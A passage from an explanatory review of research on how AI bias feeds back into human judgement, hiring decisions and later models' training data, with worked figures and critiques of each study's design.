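| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label mattered most for whether people changed their minds, which they were two to three times as likely to do if they thought the answer came from an AI, regardless of its actual source. The bias people learned depended more on the actual source than on the label. The label had no significant overall effect on learned bias, but the bias grew faster over the six blocks when people believed they were working with an AI.

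Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants thought the AI was better at the task, in which case learning from it was reasonable. They also argue that an AI's bias is easier to learn because its answers are more consistent than people's. They may be right, but swapping the labels can't test this, because the network's bias was 15 points and the bias in the human answers was about 5. Participants may have learned more from the network because it was more biased. A fairer test of consistency would use a network and a group of people with the same bias.

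In the third row of the table, human answers with a small bias made people slightly more biased when the answers were labelled as coming from an AI, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.04). If this result holds up, an AI could increase people's bias just by repeating a human bias that they would have ignored from another person.

### Biased, noisy and accurate advice

The faces experiment began with a human bias, but in a second experiment the bias came from the AI. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They did this alone at first, then for 30 trials with each of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm was always right. The biased one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. The noisy one had errors of about the same size, but in both directions.

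On each trial, participants gave an estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should get in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only afterwards, so they had to rely on their general impression of the algorithm and again could not copy its answer.

Participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average with the biased algorithm and by 0.6 points when working alone. The noisy algorithm had no clear effect on their bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5.0 points and grew by about one point per block.

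The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and a follow-up with five blocks found a larger improvement of 3.6 points. Such learning can therefore spread accuracy as well as bias, so a feedback loop with an accurate model could reduce human error.

Participants misjudged how the algorithms had affected them. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, and they rated the biased and noisy ones about equally. Yet of these two, only the biased one had shifted their estimates in one direction. Glickman and Sharot also calculate that the biased algorithm's real influence equalled the accurate one's. This is less certain, because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy, which have no natural common scale.

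People who don't notice an AI's influence on their judgement are unlikely to correct for it. An organisation that wants to know whether an AI has changed its staff's judgement would do better to test them on cases with known answers than to ask them.

### Images and stereotypes

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the people in the images were white men. In the United States, only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

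Participants saw six real faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 choices, half of the 100 participants viewed sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each. The other half viewed fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Everyone then made another 100 choices.

| Images shown | White men chosen before | White men chosen after |
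|---|---|---|
| Generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The rise was about seven points larger among people who saw the generated managers, but each group had only 50 people, so the true difference could plausibly be between 1 and 13 points. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

The choice of fractals as a control also limits what the experiment can show about AI. Photographs of real managers with the same share of white men might have had the same effect. Generated images with a realistic mix of people would have been a more useful control, because they would have isolated the effect of the skew. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, since they saw images described as financial managers and then had to pick out a financial manager.

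Seeing attractive AI-generated faces can also make people less willing to interview other job applicants. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 American adults to evaluate job applicants. Some applicants had photographs of real people, and every participant saw the same photographs and qualifications for them. Participants who also saw applicants with attractive AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of these applicants, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only ordinary photographs. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

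In the financial manager experiment, people's choices moved towards the AI's images, whereas here real people seemed worse by comparison with them. Attractiveness may explain this result better than AI does. Raters scored the generated faces 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness on average and the real ones 2.99, and the retouching was much too slight to match that difference.

Biased advice can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 participants. People looked at faces of young white men and women and chose character traits that fitted their first impression. They did this alone, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Recommendations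 that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated the original bias and even reversed it.

Advice that contradicted stereotypes spread less well than advice that reinforced them. It became more persuasive when the language model GPT-3.5 explained it with a written description of the person. The main results held up when the researchers repeated their first experiment with about twice as many people per group.

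Participants could see the recommendations while they chose, as recruiters can when they use hiring software, so Allan and colleagues measured the immediate influence of the recommendations. Their results don't show whether anyone would have kept the new pattern of choices once the recommendations stopped.

### Whether these experiments form a loop

Glickman and Sharot write that interactions between people and AI "create a feedback loop". Their experiments showed that a network trained on human answers became biased, and that the network then influenced other people's judgement. But they did not train another network on those people's answers, so the faces experiment is a single pass, in the terms used for the other cases. The dots experiment used algorithms with fixed rules, and the image experiment used a generator that did not change.

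The results still suggest what a closed loop might do. In the faces experiment, the bias was 3.1 points in the first group of people, 15.3 in the network and 6.3 in the last group. People's bias therefore doubled in one pass, and in the last block it was 3.7 times its original size. If the next network and the next group responded in the same way, the gain would be above 1 and the bias would keep growing.

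The bias could not grow at that rate for long. The network's bias can't exceed 50 points, the level at which it calls every array sad. The last group's bias was about 40% as large as the network's, and at that ratio people's bias would never exceed 20 points. By the last block the ratio was about 75%, which would put the limit near 38 points. These limits assume that people would keep trusting a network that called every array sad, which seems unlikely.

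The dots experiment, by contrast, suggests that the bias would fade. The algorithm overestimated by 25 points, but people who worked with it for five blocks overestimated by only 5. A new model trained to predict their average estimate would start with about a fifth of the original bias, a gain of roughly 0.2. Participants gave numbers for the dots but chose one of two answers for the faces. This difference is important because a model that predicts an average has no majority answer to exaggerate.

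People also corrected themselves when they worked alone. In the first group, the share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones. The last group's baseline fell similarly, from 52.2% to 49.2%. If bias learned from an AI fades in the same way, breaks from the system would weaken the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not test this and call for research on how long the effect lasts.

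A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a second network on the last group's answers, give it to new participants, and repeat this for several rounds. A parallel chain in which people never saw the network's answers would show how much of the change came from the loop.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was ill, and for the other half the rule was reversed. An invented AI was right about 50 of 60 images but always wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark.

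The task was easy, and everyone had to pass a practice round, so participants could have ignored the AI's mistakes. But in the first experiment, people who used the AI misdiagnosed an average of 2.2 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 for people working alone.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added a phase without the AI. While the AI was on, people who used it misdiagnosed 35% of the critical images, compared with 6% for the others. Once it was off, they still misdiagnosed 18%, compared with 5%. Both groups also saw five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. The people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others, so its influence extended slightly to cases it had never judged.

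In the third experiment, 197 people did both phases, in different orders. Those who began with the AI misdiagnosed 37% of the critical images with it and 33% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who began alone misdiagnosed 7%, and then 37% with the AI. Forty trials of accurate practice therefore did not protect people from bad advice. Noticing errors did not reliably protect them either, since about 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

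Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have stopped examining the images closely and needed time to start again. The results for the ambiguous images favour the first explanation, since closer attention would not have revealed a correct answer. This matters for a feedback loop because lapses in attention would probably disappear sooner than a learned rule.

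They also write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they tested people in the same session, immediately after switching the AI off. The evidence over longer periods is about other kinds of influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 people for about two weeks after they talked with a chatbot, and found that changes in their moral values had not disappeared. But a change in values after a conversation may last longer than a habit of misreading images.

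Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and experts might resist bad advice better. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier experiment on responses to mental health emergencies in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. Their later work also cites a case study by Kwong and others, which reported that clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The clinicians seemed to have learned the model's criteria unintentionally. This case study is closer to ordinary use than a laboratory task, but it can't easily rule out other reasons for the change.

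### Replication and warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their experiment with a control group that never used the AI. They also tested whether it would help to warn people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data from 243 participants.

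| Group | Errors on critical images while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The errors persisted again after the AI was turned off, although they became less common. The difference between the first and last groups in that phase, 24% compared with 6%, is good evidence that people carry over an AI's errors for at least a short time. This replication and the one by Allan and colleagues both came from the researchers who reported the original effects, so independent tests would still be useful.

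The evidence that the warning helps is less consistent. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a similar warning significantly reduced errors overall. In the larger one, warned participants followed the AI's bad advice almost as often as unwarned ones. The paper concludes that the warning helped afterwards, because unwarned participants differed significantly from the control group and warned participants did not. But the more direct comparison is between the two AI groups, and they did not differ significantly, so the warning may have helped but this experiment doesn't establish that it did.

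The wording of a warning about the AI's accuracy may also matter. Students who were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misdiagnosed 13% of the critical images while using it. The rate was 20% among students told that 80% were correct, and 29% among those given no figure. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI phase. Neither warning significantly changed how students classified the ambiguous images after the AI was turned off.

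A general warning doesn't identify the cases the AI gets wrong. In the larger experiment, participants estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its errors. A more specific warning, such as "check images with nearly equal numbers of cells", might work better, but a developer can give one only after finding the bias.

### How people's answers could return to a model

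People can pass an AI's bias back to a model without learning it themselves. Organisations often produce training labels by having people check an AI's suggestions, and any error the checkers accept goes into the data. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested this kind of work with 2,784 people, who corrected the AI less when each correction took extra effort. An organisation could reduce this source of feedback by making corrections easier, or by having people label some cases before they see the AI's suggestion. Labelling first would not solve the whole problem, because people in the faces experiment also gave their first answers before seeing the AI's, and those answers still became more biased.

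Experiments over several rounds have begun to appear, and not all of them show that AI makes matters worse. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes two. In one, Shiiku and others had networks of people, AI systems or both revise stories. The AI-only networks lost diversity, while the mixed ones kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. In the other, Gaubert and others found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

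These studies measured diversity and polarisation, so they can't show whether an error like the one in the faces experiment would grow. But they suggest that the result depends on how much people contribute in each round. People who draw on their own knowledge and experience add information from outside the system, which could dampen feedback that would grow unchecked if models learned only from the output of earlier models.

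## Hiring with language models

Large employers receive far more job applications than their staff can read, so most use software to rank or reject applicants before a person reads their applications. Some of this software scores applicants' answers to questionnaires or how they play games. Newer products use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read CVs and suggest whom to interview.

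Most employers buy these tools from other companies. One company develops a general language model, a vendor turns it into a hiring product, and an employer installs the product. A recruiter then interviews or rejects applicants based on its recommendations. A bias introduced early in this chain can reach many employers at once. It can also return to the start of the chain if the software learns what a good applicant looks like from the people an employer hires.

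### From the model to the hiring product

A vendor can try to remove a bias that came with the language model, often by deleting names and other personal details from CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on CVs without such details. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and generated a neutral CV for each. They then made 40 more versions of each CV, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from one of four ethnic groups.

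The models could still infer applicants' ethnicity and gender. When the researchers asked for each applicant's ethnicity, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Applicants' languages were the main clue, and without them one model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the models chose between applicants or scored them, they tended to favour CVs with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking a model to explain its decision first did not reliably reduce these differences and sometimes widened them.

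The stereotyped details were deliberate, so an ordinary anonymous CV would probably give weaker clues. But the results show that a vendor can still pass the bias on after deleting every name.

Bias may also be stronger when a CV contains little information. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a test in which biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when the CVs were cut to a name and a job title. This would put people with short work histories, such as school-leavers and parents returning to work, at greater risk of bias.

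### Why a shared bias does more harm

Most applicants need only one job, so being rejected by all ten employers they apply to is much worse than being rejected by nine. The harm from a bias therefore depends on whether different employers reject the same people.

Suppose every employer would reject half of its applicants for ordinary reasons, independently of other employers. But each employer's software is biased against a fifth of applicants, perhaps because of an unusual career history, and rejects 90% of them. Every employer then rejects 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of applicants.

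If the biases are unrelated, each employer's software penalises a different random fifth of applicants, and the average applicant's chance of being rejected by all *n* employers is 0.58ⁿ. If the employers share the same bias, they all penalise the same fifth, and that chance is 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Applications | Rejected everywhere, unrelated biases | Rejected everywhere, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
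| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 2.4% |

Both columns have the same total number of rejections, and an audit of any one employer would give the same result in either case. But after ten applications, a shared bias leaves about 16 times as many people without any success as unrelated biases do. Under the shared bias, 35% of the penalised fifth have had no success. Applying to more employers works well against unrelated biases, because each employer is a fresh chance, but much less well against a shared one.

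The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies from 2019 to 2021, and found that discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between companies. Shared software could make discrimination more uniform. By May 2023, more than 60 of America's 100 largest companies were using products from one vendor, HireVue.

### Four million real applications

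Researchers call this dependence on the same or similar software an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop whose plants are all vulnerable to the same disease. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants and recommendations were real, though the vendor's models were not language models.

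Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers count these applicants as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model hadn't recommended.

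The researchers first looked for racial disparities, using a rule of thumb from American employment law. A position has "adverse impact" on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. When they pooled all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the test, and pymetrics had reported a similar result.

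Testing each position separately showed an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with an adverse impact on each group received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives an example of how pooling positions can hide bias. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out. An employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit could miss a bias in the job it is filling. The official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software seems to tell auditors to pool the data in this way.

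The study can't show that these tools "increase racial bias", as Stanford HAI also says they do, because it doesn't compare them with how the same employers chose applicants before. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

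### Rejected by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues then counted how many people were rejected from every position they applied for, which they call systemic rejection. Among people who made four applications, 10% were rejected from all of them, compared with 4% of people who made ten. As a rough guide, if each of four positions independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four. In a more exact comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers found that systemic rejection was more common than independent decisions would produce at every number of applications.

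This is partly because applicants can take the games only once in 330 days, so different employers' models evaluate the same results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Most of the excess came from separate models that made similar decisions.

Similar decisions are not necessarily biased. Someone who is poorly suited to ten jobs may deserve ten rejections, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability. People who find work also stop applying, so those who apply ten times may include an unusually large share of weak candidates.

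The researchers partly addressed these problems with a simulation. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. The researchers then simulated each person applying to a random selection of plausible jobs. Applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

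They also applied their method to the 83,000 invented applications sent by Kline and colleagues, and found no more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralised software. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed the applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers would agree to some extent about whom to reject even without shared software.

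### Ten language models and the same applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten providers for shared bias. The prompts described invented applicants, so the results show what the models would recommend, not what happened to real applicants.

Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two short career profiles, and the model chose which person to interview. The researchers made eight versions of one profile, changing the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman and the graduation year to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They wrote 760 comparisons across 76 occupations and ran each version 20 times on each model.

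Developers train a base model on large amounts of text, then post-train it, using example answers and other feedback, to follow instructions and give useful responses. In a comparison of ten models before and after post-training, this second stage made them better at choosing people whose skills and experience matched the vacancy. It also widened the gap against older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with the gap growing in eight of the ten models. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly, but post-training had no consistent effect on these preferences.

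The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average exclusion rate | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |

If ten models each chose between two applicants at random and independently, at least nine would reject a given applicant about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). The actual rates are much higher, but most of the increase after post-training came from better agreement about qualifications. The average exclusion rate of 17.3% is not a measure of bias, because ten perfect and unbiased models would all reject the weaker applicant in each contest, which would make the rate 50%.

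The range across groups is a better measure, because all eight versions of a profile had the same qualifications. The models excluded the least affected group in 12.2% of the 760 contests (about 93) and the most affected group in 21.7% (about 165). Age explains most of the difference. The average exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

This is good evidence that separate companies can produce models with a similar bias, so an employer that deliberately chooses a different supplier from its competitors may still end up with that bias. The size of the bias in real hiring is uncertain. The researchers tested fairly small open models that could run on a single graphics processor, and they did not use full CVs. They also changed only the graduation year to make an applicant older, so some models may have been reacting to a career that looked modest for someone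 of that age.

Bone and colleagues could examine the intermediate versions of only one model. Its age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. The same step also improved the model's judgement of qualifications the most, so an employer would not want to go back to the base model. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies use their own post-training data instead of common public collections, and that regulators measure how closely different employers' biases match, because no single employer can see this.

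### Recruiters who follow biased advice

A recruiter could, in principle, stop a biased recommendation from affecting an applicant. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. They asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 jobs, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how strongly it favoured one race.

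According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. Their choices became skewed when the AI was biased. According to the TechRepublic headline, they followed its biased recommendations 90% of the time. The skew probably came from the AI's advice, since participants had shown no racial preference without it.

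A recruiter who followed 90% of an AI's recommendations, whichever applicant it recommended, would pass on four fifths of its bias. Suppose the AI compares 100 pairs of equally good applicants, one white and one Black, and recommends the white applicant in 70 pairs. The recruiter would then interview the white applicant in 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 pairs. That is 16 more than an even split, compared with 20 more for the AI.

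The AI had less influence when its bias was easy to see. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes Kyra Wilson as saying that unless bias was obvious, "people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". A moderate bias is rarely obvious to one recruiter. If an AI favours white applicants in 60% of equal pairs, a recruiter would need to see about 100 pairs before the skew was clearly more than chance. A vendor with thousands of applications could detect it easily, so it makes sense to place the main check with the vendor. General warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments, so they are not a reliable substitute.

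The experiment measured choices people made while they could see the AI's advice, so it provides little evidence about whether they would keep the bias afterwards. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite some research in which following hiring software led employers to better or less conventional applicants, and other research in which people who used such software discriminated more than people who worked without it.

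### A bias that no one put there

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can form a new bias from the results of its own hiring decisions. The biases discussed so far came from the model's training or from the researchers.

The experiment used a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player chooses an applicant, immediately learns whether the hire succeeded, and tries to make as many successful hires as possible. The vacancies fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't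 know this.

The model's underlying program doesn't change during the game, but the conversation includes a record of earlier rounds, which influences the model's next choice.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different jobs with a stratification index. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its jobs, a measure of how evenly they were spread over the four types:

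*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the group's jobs that are of each type. An even spread gives an entropy of 2, and a group confined to one type has an entropy of 0. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups. The following table shows how much a group with ten jobs would contribute.

| How the ten jobs divide among the four types | 2 minus entropy |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.03 |
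| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Random assignment scored 0.25, because small numbers come out uneven by chance. People scored 0.84. The most advanced model tested from each family averaged 1.39, roughly the score a player would get if eight or nine of each group's ten jobs were of the same type. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to the maximum.

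### How early luck lasts

Each type of job comes up about ten times in a game. Suppose a player keeps hiring from the same group until one of its members fails. The first group tried as doctors has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of ten successes in a row, in which case the player never tries the other three groups as doctors. If the group's first member fails, the player moves to another group and may never come back. Either way, the player's record seems to support the choice because it contains few or no results for the alternatives.

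The player has explored too little. Each choice either repeats what has worked before or gathers information about an alternative, and a player who stops gathering information too early can't discover a mistake. Lenders that never approve applicants from a group they believe to be risky have the same problem. In the original experiment, a few lucky results also led people to stereotype some groups as more competent or more caring than others.

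In this game, every possible choice has a 90% chance of success, so a player who gives every doctor's job to the Tufa does as well, on average, as one who spreads the jobs evenly. This sorting harms only the other groups, and the instruction to maximise successful hires therefore does not discourage a model from doing it.

The researchers checked whether the models already had associations that affected their choices, for example because one of the invented names sounded more like a doctor's. If so, the same group should have got the same jobs in every game. In most cases the pattern varied from game to game about as much as it did for people, which suggests it arose by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it sorted the groups more than any other non-reasoning model, but its pattern also varied the least, so some of its sorting was probably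 not due to chance.

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors in every family tested. They also did better on a standard test of social bias that uses separate questions. A vendor relying on such a test could therefore choose a model more likely to develop a bias in use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. If the trend continued, those would sort at least as much, but a few generations are a weak basis for predicting the next.

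### Which remedies worked

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, the first of which was to change how the model generated its answers. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference in most cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, had a statistically significant effect on only one of the four models tested, and that model still scored above the human average.

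The researchers also lowered the chance of success in the game from 90% to 10%. Early hires then usually failed, so the models had more reason to try other groups and sorted the groups less. The score of GPT-4o, the fairest model under these conditions, fell to the level of random assignment. But when they gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o's score rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning.

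More information about each person also helped. In a version of the game about settling refugees in different cities, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The researchers conclude that relevant details help more. The two pairs support this, but tattoo shape alone lowered the index about as much as age alone (0.44 and 0.43), so some of the benefit may come from having something other than ethnicity to explain the results.

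The most effective remedy was to reward diverse hiring as well as successful hiring in the instructions. Nearly all the models then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. Telling models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values fairness, worked less well and less consistently, so a measurable reward may affect these models more than a general principle does.

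Rewarding diversity prevents the sorting, but it doesn't make the model better at judging people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this reward can reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in their success rates, for instance because of unequal education. A real employer would also have to check whether discrimination law allows its software to use group membership.

In another test, the groups did differ. Each had a 90% chance of success in its best type of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They did no better after 80 rounds. The researchers attribute this to too little exploration, but the task may have been close to impossible. Even splitting 80 hires equally would give only five results for each group in each type of job, far too few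 to tell 90% from 75% reliably.

### From new employees to the next model

The hiring game creates a feedback loop because the result of each hire affects the model's next choice. But the loop includes only the model and its record of results, and leaves out vendors, recruiters and applicants who give up after repeated rejections.

The other studies each cover one or two steps in the feedback loop. Bone and colleagues show that models from different developers share a bias, Bommasani and colleagues show that one vendor's recommendations go against the same people at many employers, and Wilson and colleagues show that people pass on biased recommendations. None followed a bias through recruiters' decisions into a workforce and from there into the next model.

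At some vendors, a model's hiring recommendations can affect the data used to train later models. Pymetrics used a client's current employees as examples of success, so anyone hired on its recommendation could later become an example for a new model. Bana suspects that many of these workforces were not very diverse, though the researchers had no data on this. If a tenth of an employer's staff belong to a minority group, a set of 50 examples would contain about five of its members, and the model would have to learn from those five what a successful applicant from that group looks like. Pymetrics tried to correct its models for racial differences before using them, which should weaken the feedback. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that later products in an AI supply chain may also feed their outputs back to earlier ones, with little transparency about where the data came from.

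### Slow and sparse feedback

One objection to applying the hiring game to real employers is that they seldom learn so much so quickly. It may take a year to find out whether a new employee is any good, and the answer is often unclear. Many screening tools never receive this information, so they can't learn from their own hires.

Slow feedback would slow the loop down, but it could also make mistakes more likely. Suppose 90% of a group would succeed in a job, and the employer has hired two of its members. There is a 19% chance that at least one of them fails, which would make the group's success rate look like 50% or less. With 20 hires, a rate that low would be extremely rare. An employer that hires slowly would also take longer to correct the false impression.

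Wu and colleagues' main experiments gave the result after every hire, so they don't show which of these effects is stronger. The sorting also appeared when there were no points to win and models placed refugees in cities (an average index of 1.13) or conscripts in military camps (1.26). The researchers expect the problem to become more relevant as companies give language models a lasting memory and more freedom to act. But real applicants come with detailed CVs, and many jobs have success rates well below 90%. Both conditions reduced the sorting in the experiments, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary hiring than in the original game.

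Employers can get better feedback by also considering people their software doesn't recommend. In Smith's interview, Bana advises them to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, much as a lender might approve some loans at random. At the average position in the pymetrics data, the software turned down about 1,000 people. Interviewing a random 5% of them would mean 50 extra interviews, enough to estimate the share of good candidates among the rejected to within about 14 percentage points. The employer would learn less about their job performance, because it would hire only a few of them.

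## Training models on the output of earlier models

In most of the cases so far, a model's output affects later data by changing what people do. The text, images or labels that a model produces can also become training data directly, so a bias can pass from one model to the next even if nobody's behaviour or judgement changes.

### How output gets into training data

Model output reaches later models by three main routes. The first is publication, in which people post generated text and images online and developers later collect them with other web data. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) gives the example of image searches for baby peacocks, where unrealistic AI-generated pictures have come to dominate the results.

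The second route is labelling. If a photo service suggests tags and users accept them, the service stores the model's guesses as though people had made them. In the third route, developers deliberately have models write training examples for later models, partly because human-made data are scarce. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven such methods.

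Published text may also have passed through several models before anyone trains on it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 calls to the same language model, with each call relaying the important parts to the next. Of 26 details in the article, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names lasted much better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that, in similar chains, open-ended instructions pulled texts towards a common form more strongly than instructions to rephrase. Neither study retrained a model, so the distortion was limited to the text.

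### A dataset with human and model labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study what happens when a model is retrained on data that includes labels from earlier models. In their procedure, a developer trains the first model only on examples labelled by people. In each later round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. The developer adds both sets to the old data and trains a new model on the whole collection, without knowing which labels came from people.

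Suppose the task is to tag photographs of cyclists as male or female, but the pictures are too blurred to tell (all figures here are invented). Of the first 1,000 human labels, 60% are "male". A model trained on these labels could sample, choosing each label at random in proportion to its probability, and would then label about 60% of new pictures male. If it always chose the more likely label, it would label all of them male.

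The table shows the effect on the dataset if each round adds 100 human labels and 400 model labels.

| Share of "male" labels in the data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model samples | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model picks the likelier label | 60% | 71% | 76% | 79% | 87% | 92% |

The human labels never change, and they are the only reason the second row stops at 92%. Developers still have a reason to prefer the second model, because it matches human labels 60% of the time, while the sampling model matches them only 52% of the time. As in the faces experiment, the problem arises only in cases that are hard to judge.

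Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's output stays within some small amount, δ, of the bias in its training data. They proved that the bias then never moves further from that of the original human data than

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ.

If models supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ, and if they supply 80%, it is 5δ. The simple loop equation gives the same limit. In the long run, models supply a fraction *k* / (*m* + *k*) of the data, so that fraction of any added bias carries over to the next model, which may add up to δ of its own. The gain is therefore *k* / (*m* + *k*), and δ / (1 − gain) equals the formula above.

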